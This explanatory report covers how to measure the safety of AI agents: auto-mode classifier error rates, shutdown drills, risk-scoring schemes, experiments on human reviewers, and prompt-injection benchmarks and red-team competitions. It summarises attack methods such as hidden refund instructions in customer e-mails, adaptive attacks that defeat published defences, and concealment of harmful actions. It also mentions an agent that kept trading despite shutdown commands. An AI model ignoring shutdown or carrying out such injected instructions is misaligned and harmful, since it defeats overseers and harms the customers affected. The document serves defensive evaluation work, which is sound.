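The full check blocks far fewer legitimate calls than the first stage alone, but it misses more harmful ones. This is expected if the later stage re-examines only the calls that the first stage blocked, because it can then release both legitimate and harmful calls but can't block any that the first stage allowed.

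The better version depends on what the errors cost. Suppose the shop's check had the same error rates as Anthropic's on real actions, and 100 of its 10,000 monthly tool calls were harmful. The first stage alone would let about 7 harmful calls through and block about 840 legitimate ones. The full check would let 17 harmful calls through and block about 40 legitimate ones. If a wrong block costs $5 of staff time and a harmful call costs $200, the full check is cheaper, at about $3,600 against $5,500. If a harmful call costs $1,000, the first stage alone is cheaper, at $10,800 against $17,200. The two break even at about $385 per harmful call. The shop could therefore use a strict check for payments and a lenient one for notes on orders.

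The 17% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test with much worse results. The test used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or cleaning up old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the situation was. The agent took 253 actions, which a second model labelled as harmful or legitimate, with some human verification. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%).

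Both error rates are higher than Anthropic's, so a different trade-off between the two errors can't explain the gap. The scenarios were probably harder, and the labels may have been stricter. Many of the misses came from gaps in coverage. Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier, which let through 64 of the 91 harmful ones (70.3%). The other 51 missed actions never reached it, so a better classifier would not have caught them. BestHub explains that auto mode permits edits to files within the project folder without this review.

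On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that the company cited a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode's classifier caught 89% of planted dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the mode stayed opt-in for enterprise customers at first, to give administrators time to review the change. Planted commands may differ from the mistakes that agents make on their own, so the classifier may not catch 89% of those mistakes.

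The number of calls a control blocks does not show how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team finds a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. An overcautious classifier could produce the same figure. A team can find wrongly blocked calls by reviewing a sample of blocks, but to find harmful calls that the classifier misses, it has to plant some in a test copy of the system. If 1 allowed call in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 allowed calls will contain no harmful ones about 82% of the time.

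### Revoking, stopping and undoing

Because some harmful actions will get through, the shop also needs to know how quickly it can cut the agent off. A tester measures the time to revoke access by withdrawing the agent's credentials while a test copy keeps sending harmless requests, then timing how long it takes from the withdrawal to the last request that a tool accepts. That request may come well after the dashboard shows "revoked". Short-lived credentials set an upper limit on how long access can last. Under the 15-minute rule in the policy code, a stolen credential expires within 15 minutes even if nobody notices the theft.

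Testing whether an agent can be stopped requires a separate drill. OWASP warns that agents can ignore shutdown commands sent through software, and describes a trading agent that keeps trading until staff disconnect the network by hand. The drill should therefore use a switch outside the agent's control, start while the agent is busy, and run until the last action has taken effect. Huang and colleagues include a "millisecond kill-switch" that cuts an agent's network access after a critical alert, but they give no measured times. Agents in their design place requests in a queue for the gateway, so a drill would also have to check what happens to requests already waiting.

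To measure the share of actions that can be undone, a tester tries to reverse several changes of each type in a test copy of the system. If a shop's agent makes 3,000 refunds and adds 9,000 notes to orders in a month, and staff can delete the notes but not recover the refunds, 75% of its changes are reversible. The shop should also report the share by value, because the refunds account for all the money.

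These controls together determine how much the shop could lose. With a cap of $200 per refund, a limit of 50 refunds an hour and two hours until someone detects the problem, the worst case is:

$200 × 50 × 2 = $20,000

This calculation assumes that the agent stops at the moment of detection. If it takes another 15 minutes to revoke access, the loss rises by $2,500. The payment service must also enforce the cap and the hourly limit. The agent normally handles about 14 requests an hour, but a hijacked agent could work much faster, so the busiest hour on record can't be used in place of an enforced limit. Detection time is the least reliable number in the calculation because no setting can guarantee it. A ceiling of $10,000 a day on total refunds would limit each day's loss even if detection took longer.

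### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

The shop can calculate its loss from refunds, but it can't easily put a price on a leaked address or a corrupted memory. Scoring schemes use people's judgement to assign numbers to such risks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present one from Singapore in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Two of them work for the government's technology agency there.

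Their framework starts from an agent's parts, its design and its capabilities, such as making payments or running code. A register links each of these to risks and each risk to controls. Assessors rate a risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and the organisation sets a minimum for each. A risk needs controls if it reaches both:

impact ≥ impact threshold **and** likelihood ≥ likelihood threshold

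For a hypothetical research agent, the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Attacks through malicious websites score 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so they need controls. Applying these thresholds reduces the agent's 38 applicable risks to 10, which have 17 controls in total. A hypothetical coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain when both thresholds are 3.

For agents that make payments, the register suggests asking the user to confirm each transaction, or letting the agent only propose payments that a separate system then executes.

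The thresholds can exclude serious risks. If the shop rated theft of its payment credentials at 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the research agent's thresholds would require no further controls, although they would require them for a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A simple remedy is to require controls for every risk with an impact of 5.

The worked example also shows how easily such a register becomes inconsistent. The main text lists unsanitised inputs and delayed failure detection among the 10 relevant risks, but both score below the thresholds in the appendix. Missing decision traces appear twice in the appendix, with an impact rating of 1 in one place and 2 in the other. The text cites risks 53 and 54, but the printed register ends at 46, so the numbering probably changed between drafts. An organisation using the framework would need someone to check for such errors.

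### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a flaw's technical severity with the characteristics of the agent that has it. The severity score comes from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an established scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. An assessor then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table shows how the shop might score its refund agent.

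| Factor | Refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | Pays refunds up to $200 | 1 |
| Power of its tools | Can read and write, within narrow limits | 0.5 |
| Natural language controls its actions | E-mails lead to tool calls | 1 |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | Order data only | 0.5 |
| Varies between identical inputs | Some, within limits | 0.5 |
| Decisions are hard to trace | Partial logs | 0.5 |
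| Keeps memory between sessions | Remembers past complaints | 1 |
| Changes identity or role | One fixed account | 0 |
| Works with other agents | None | 0 |
| Modifies itself | No | 0 |

The factor sum is 5. Two more inputs are multipliers. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong ones. The formulas are:

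uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, a working demonstration and no safeguards, the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.4. The AIVSS score is therefore 7.4, which is in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5 and bring the AIVSS score to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises deployers to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because patching the flaw would do little.

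The AIVSS formula makes it harder to set priorities among serious flaws. In OWASP's ten worked examples, none of which gives credit for safeguards, three flaws are critical, three high, three medium and one low by CVSS score. By AIVSS score, seven are critical and three high.

The mitigation factor can lower a flaw's score below its CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. The factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS score. For strong safeguards it is 0.67, so a flaw with them can never score above 6.7, and one rated 9.4 by CVSS would drop to "medium". OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it with data from real deployments.

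Earlier versions of AIVSS calculated scores quite differently. Starlog describes one that multiplied nine factor scores. If each factor scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product would be 0.002. Huang and colleagues, who cite version 0.5, give a supply-chain problem with a CVSS score of 9.3 an overall score of 5.0, and their platform responds by tracking it, patching it and notifying the owner. Under version 0.8, a flaw with that CVSS score gets at least 9.3 unless the assessor gives credit for safeguards. Spektion notes that AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. Anyone comparing two scores should check that they come from the same version.

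### Is it sound to add or multiply such scores?

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distances between them. Adding the scores therefore relies on two unsupported assumptions, that "full" autonomy is twice as much as "partial" autonomy and that half a point of autonomy matters as much as half a point of memory.

Changing the numbers assigned to the labels, while keeping their order, can change which agent looks riskier. Suppose one agent scores "partial" on four factors and another scores "full" on one factor and "partial" on one. With AIVSS's values, the sums are 2.0 and 1.5, so the first agent looks riskier. If "partial" counts as 0.2 instead of 0.5, which fits the label equally well, the sums are 0.8 and 1.2, and the ranking reverses.

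Multiplication has the same problem. Khoo and colleagues write "impact × likelihood" in a comparison table, but their worked examples avoid the problem by applying the two thresholds separately. If the shop multiplied its scores, stolen credentials with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would score 10, below frequent overpayments at 3 × 4 = 12. But if impacts of 5 and 3 mean $1 million and $10,000, and likelihoods of 2 and 4 mean 1% and 30% a year, the scores rank the risks in the wrong order, because the expected annual losses are $10,000 for the credentials and $3,000 for the overpayments. The worst-case calculation of $20,000 doesn't have this problem because it multiplies real quantities: dollars per refund, refunds per hour and hours.

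OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or rank flaws by decimals within a band, but its formula adds ordinal factor scores. OWASP also treats a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, as meaningful. If a second assessor scored the refund agent's memory and the traceability of its decisions half a point lower each, the flaw's score would fall from 7.4 to 6.9 and its rating from "high" to "medium", although the agent had not changed.

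Such scores can still help a team decide what to discuss first, especially when one agent scores higher than another on every factor, but they are too fragile to determine whether an agent passes. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent assessors give the same agent similar scores under either scheme, or whether higher scores predict more incidents. Khoo and colleagues state that their framework has not been empirically evaluated. In a useful first study, several assessors would separately score the same 30 agents, and the researchers would then count each agent's incidents over the following year.

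## How is human oversight measured?

Many controls on agents rely on a person to approve or reject what the agent proposes. At the shop, every refund above $200 goes to staff for approval. An assessor can confirm this in the settings within minutes, but the settings show only that someone must click a button before the money goes out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains that if the click is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The EU AI Act requires human oversight but sets no minimum share of the agent's errors that reviewers must catch.

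*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some cases involved both. People report damage more often than uneventful approvals, so these figures don't show how often review fails.

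*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clear risk that people will start to rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions. It holds the regulated organisation responsible for countering this through training and internal processes. To know whether these work, the organisation needs to measure how people review the suggestions.

### Approval rates, review times and escalations

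The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect but one of the hardest to interpret, because it doesn't show how many of the approved actions should have been rejected. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Suppose the shop's staff also approve 97% of the 400 larger refunds they see in a month, and reject 12. If only those 12 were bad, the staff made no mistakes. If 40 were bad, including those 12, they caught only 30% of them.

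Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything it asks them about. But a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the rejection rate is also a poor measure of safety.

Review time gives some evidence of whether people check an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. If an employee needs 30 seconds to open a customer's photo and order history, an approval after five seconds shows that the employee didn't look at them. A long review proves less, because the employee may have been doing something else. Logging whether the employee opened the evidence is a better measure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance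 and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, employees who know their review times are checked can wait before approving.

An escalation is a case that the agent or its software passes to a person. The useful rate is the share of cases needing escalation that were escalated. The shop's agent overpaid on 12 of the 400 orders above the limit, so at most 97% of those orders had reached staff. The shop should also count needless escalations, because they use up the reviewers' attention. For agents that work alone until a problem arises, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* measures the handover, including how long a person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

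Companies use "interruption" for different events. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Anthropic counts the times a user interrupts the agent. A low number is convenient for Cursor's users, but in Anthropic's case it means that people seldom stepped in.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. It can analyse these calls only one at a time. Because of privacy constraints, Anthropic had its model Claude classify the data instead of having staff read it.

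Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude stopped by itself to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

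Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions may also increase partly because users who have turned off the prompts have no other way to stop the agent, or because experienced users attempt harder tasks. The 9% interruption rate also doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions, since few of the common reasons for interrupting had to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

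Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share with apparent human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default in Claude Code on several plans. Anyone repeating the study would have to separate users who chose to give up manual approval from those who never changed the default.

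### More trust or less care?

A fall in approvals can mean that people have learned where the agent is reliable, or that they have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with well-placed trust, but an agent can succeed at a task even if it did something unsafe while completing it.

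Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who did not. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show what caused what.

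To tell the two explanations apart, an organisation has to check the actions that people no longer review. If the shop stopped reviewing refunds below $300, it could examine 50 of them each month after payment. It could also test whether staff still catch bad refunds above $300. If the sampled refunds are sound and staff still catch the bad ones, the trust is probably justified.

### Experiments on reviewers

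Researchers can measure how well people review by showing them actions already known to be bad. Three experiments from 2026 did this.

| Experiment | Bad actions shown to each person | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence view | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
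| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic, coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the file. The plain prompt describes only the last step, sending a file to an approved auditor, so even an attentive reviewer can't see the problem. The consequence view explains what the file contains and links to the evidence. The full log contains the same facts, and the difference in results between the two could be due to chance. The clearer gain came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence view and 16 with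 the plain prompt, a difference that would add about two hours a month for the shop's 400 refunds.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Some were asked to approve every action, some saw only the actions that a model had escalated, and some wrote their own rules in advance. Those who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me" and then said yes, so fewer prompts did not lead to more careful answers. Some of this "overreach" may have been welcome, since 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

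In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers, reviewers caught a smaller share of bad actions than in the other two experiments, even though the commands were clearly dangerous. Each tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts and didn't know what the study measured. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But bad actions were also much rarer than in the other two experiments, as they are in real work. Tests in which half the actions are bad probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

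Low human scores don't mean a classifier should replace every reviewer. Willison, a software blogger, accepts that people tire of confirmations but points out that Anthropic's automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic also cautions in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge an agent's finished work. A new display had little effect on accuracy (77% against 73%). But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

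### A planted-error test for the refund agent

The shop can run a similar test on its own staff. A manager writes 20 bad refund proposals that look real, for example by using a photo from another order or repeating a claim the shop has already paid. The software mixes them into the month's 400 real cases and blocks payment on any that staff approve. Staff know that the shop runs such tests, but not when. The shop also tracks how many good refunds they reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every bad one.

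Suppose staff catch 14 of the 20, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. That is enough to show that staff fell short if the shop required 90%, but not enough to show whether they met a requirement of 75%.

The number of plants needed for a margin of error *m*, at an expected catch rate *p*, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

With p = 0.7, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 81 planted cases, and a margin of 5 points requires about 323. If the shop planted 81 in one month, they would make up a sixth of everything staff reviewed, and staff would soon be on their guard. It could instead plant 20 a month for four months, although the combined figure might then hide a decline. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one tired employee handles most of the planted cases.

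The shop should also break the results down by type of error. Staff might catch all ten duplicate claims but only four of ten false photos, in which case they need a better way to check photos. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing planted errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

### When can the shop lift approval?

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation lifts the approval requirement for a type of action once the agent's record meets a set threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes measuring, for each skill, the share of outputs that a human had to correct, and requires a person to authorise each promotion. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, adds automatic demotion when a metric worsens, for example after a model upgrade. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic Trust Framework* sets gates for promotion through levels from "Intern" to "Principal".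 *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing in which agents can read data and edit the user's own files freely, but need approval for every job they submit. Its developers would lift that requirement only with evidence that the agent works reliably without human correction.

The main argument for graduated autonomy is that human attention is limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks get longer, and proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Anthropic similarly advises governments not to require approval of every action. This advice would suit a company that sells agents, but it is also consistent with its reviewers' 5% catch rate late in a session. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because people who saw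 fewer prompts did not use the remaining ones better.

How long a clean record has to be depends on the failure rate the organisation will tolerate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a formula for N independent actions without a failure:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

Here ε is the tolerable failure rate and δ is the accepted chance that an agent failing at that rate passes by luck. If the shop wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refunds between $200 and $400 are bad, it needs 299 consecutive refunds without a failure. At that confidence, ten clean refunds would only rule out failure rates above about 26%. Refunds that resemble each other provide less evidence, so 299 is a minimum.

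A more basic problem, also raised in the same paper, is that the agent built its record while a human was rejecting its mistakes. If the shop counts only approved refunds, a clean record may reflect the staff's checking more than the agent's reliability. Counting rejections as failures helps, but staff also miss some bad refunds. If they catch 70% of them, as in the planted-error test, the shop needs about 427 refunds without a rejection to support the same claim. If they catch 48%, the bottom of the confidence interval, it needs about 623.

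Even a long record may not include rare, costly errors. If one refund request in 1,000 contains an attack that takes over the agent, there is a 74% chance that none of the 299 refunds included one. Raising the agent's cap to $400 per refund doubles the worst-case loss from one takeover from $20,000 to $40,000, or an average of $40 per request. If reviewers would stop 70% of that loss, a review is worth $28, while the staff time might cost $5. The shop could stop requiring approval after lowering the possible loss, for example by limiting unreviewed refunds to $2,000 a day. The average loss would then be at most $2 per request if staff stopped each attack within a day, so a $5 review would cost more than the attack losses it prevented.

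## How is security against attack measured?

The estimate of takeover losses assumed that one refund request in 1,000 contains an attack that takes over the agent. The true figure depends on how often attackers write to the shop and how often their attacks work. Testers can measure only how often attacks work, which they do by attacking a copy of the agent and counting their successes. Much of this testing uses prompt injection, because language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from the other text they read, and any customer can send the refund agent text.

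### A prompt injection test from set-up to score

A tester needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a way to check the outcome of each. At the shop, the tester copies the order and payment systems, fills the copies with invented customers and has the agent answer an e-mail about a late parcel. The same e-mail contains a planted instruction to refund $150 on a stranger's order. After the run, a program compares the payment ledger and order records with their earlier state to see whether the refund was paid. It also checks whether the customer received the right delivery date and whether anything else changed.

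Suppose a tester pairs each of 20 legitimate tasks with each of 10 attacker goals, giving 200 cases, and the agent makes 1,600 tool calls across them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the first three metrics in the table. The table also uses a simple version of the unsafe action rate, one of several metrics that *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes calculating from traces.

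| Metric | What the tester counts | Shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness without attack | Legitimate tasks solved when nobody attacks | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Usefulness under attack | Cases in which the agent solved the legitimate task with no harmful side effects | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Attack success rate | Cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Unsafe action rate | Tool calls that broke a security rule | 32 of 1,600 (2%) |

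The attack success rate means little without the two usefulness figures, because an agent that ignored every e-mail would score a perfect 0%. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can achieve it.

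The unsafe action rate captures partial failures. If the agent opens a stranger's order but never pays the refund, the attack fails, yet the agent has read private data. But the rate falls if the agent makes more harmless calls, so a tester should also report the number of unsafe calls. The tester must also decide whether to include calls that another control blocked. If the agent requests a $270 refund and the payment service refuses it, the model has made an unsafe call, but the system as a whole has prevented the refund.

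AgentDojo scores its cases with fixed programs because an injection that fools the agent might also fool an AI judge.

### AgentDojo and the 2025 hijacking test

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 legitimate tasks and 629 attack cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Models from 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. These attacks were mostly generic, and Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence against any one known attack is very easy to build. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

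In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a test of agent hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute has since become CAISI, the NIST center that runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks, then measured the attacks' success on other workspace tasks they had held back.

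The strongest old attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The model was the same both times, so the whole increase came from the attacks. The testers used held-back tasks, so they could rule out that the new attacks worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target. The 81% comes from the best new attack on one model that is now old, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general.

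CAISI also found that an average can hide the results that matter most. Across five attacker goals, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The shop's 6% has the same weakness, because the 12 successes could all be useless notes on orders or all be exports of the customer list. The tester should report each goal separately, along with the loss a successful attack could cause.

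### What public competitions found

A few government staff can try only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, has since run public competitions in which anyone can attack simulated agents for prize money. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers eventually got every model to commit every kind of violation tested. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat.

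*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

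The 27.1% rate from 2025 is successes per user session, while the single-digit rate from 2026 is successes per attempt. The second competition also required concealment and used other scenarios, so the drop doesn't show that agents became much safer in a year. If both rates are calculated per attempt, and direct and hidden attacks are counted together for 2025, the overall rates are about 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026.

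Claude Opus 4.5's result also looks less reassuring when counted by scenario. Although only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% counts everyone's attempts, including clumsy ones by beginners, while the 35% is closer to what a determined group can achieve. For an organization with one agent and one set of tools, it matters more whether anyone can find an attack that works on that agent.

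Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the most skilled attackers could exceed these rates if they had the same knowledge.

The models' ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models took part, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although others came from the US and UK government institutes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models differed sharply and that more capable models were not consistently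 safer, so such comparisons can help a deployer choose a model.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

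### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden content from a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

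In the automated attacks, software writes a text, scores how the defended system responds and uses the score to write better ones. The table shows three defences tested on AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
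| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate detectors did little better. The adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate messages. At the shop, it might block a customer's message that says "please send the refund to my new card".

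Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together found a working attack in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people succeeded. Even so, a developer whose defence has survived only automated attacks can't assume it would survive human attackers.

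The attackers in this study had large computing budgets and, against the detectors, saw the detector's confidence score after each try, whereas someone who e-mails the shop sees only the reply. But secrecy offered limited protection in the one case where the researchers compared attackers with and without inside knowledge. MELON, a defence that depends partly on a hidden prompt, failed against 76% of attacks that did not use knowledge of how it works and 95% of those that did.

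### Why a fixed test set loses value

A fixed set of attacks is inexpensive to run, repeatable, and useful for checking whether a software update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But its score becomes less informative once developers know the attacks, because they can train a model on them or tune a detector to catch them all without making the agent much harder to attack in new ways. This can also happen unintentionally, since the attacks become public and may end up in new models' training data.

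Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A buyer should therefore ask when the testers wrote their attacks and whether the vendor had seen them. The same questions apply to private certification standards such as AIUC-1, which also relies on adversarial tests.

A benchmark's legitimate tasks become outdated too. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some of its third-party text contains instructions that the agent should follow. An agent that ignores every instruction in such text would do well on a test where all of them are malicious, but badly on AgentDyn. The refund agent also has to judge which instructions to follow, since nearly every customer's e-mail asks it to do something.

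Organisers can slow this loss of value by keeping attacks private and replacing them regularly. Gray Swan planned a private leaderboard based on its 2025 competition, and Dziemian and colleagues intend to update theirs every quarter. When attacks are kept private, however, outsiders can't check whether they are strong or whether the scoring is fair.

### Results for the models of 2026

AI companies release many new models with a "system card", a report of safety tests. Anthropic's cards have included unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. The table draws on four articles about these cards, two from The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later article) and two from VentureBeat.

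| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
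| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test of hidden instructions | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test of hidden instructions | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

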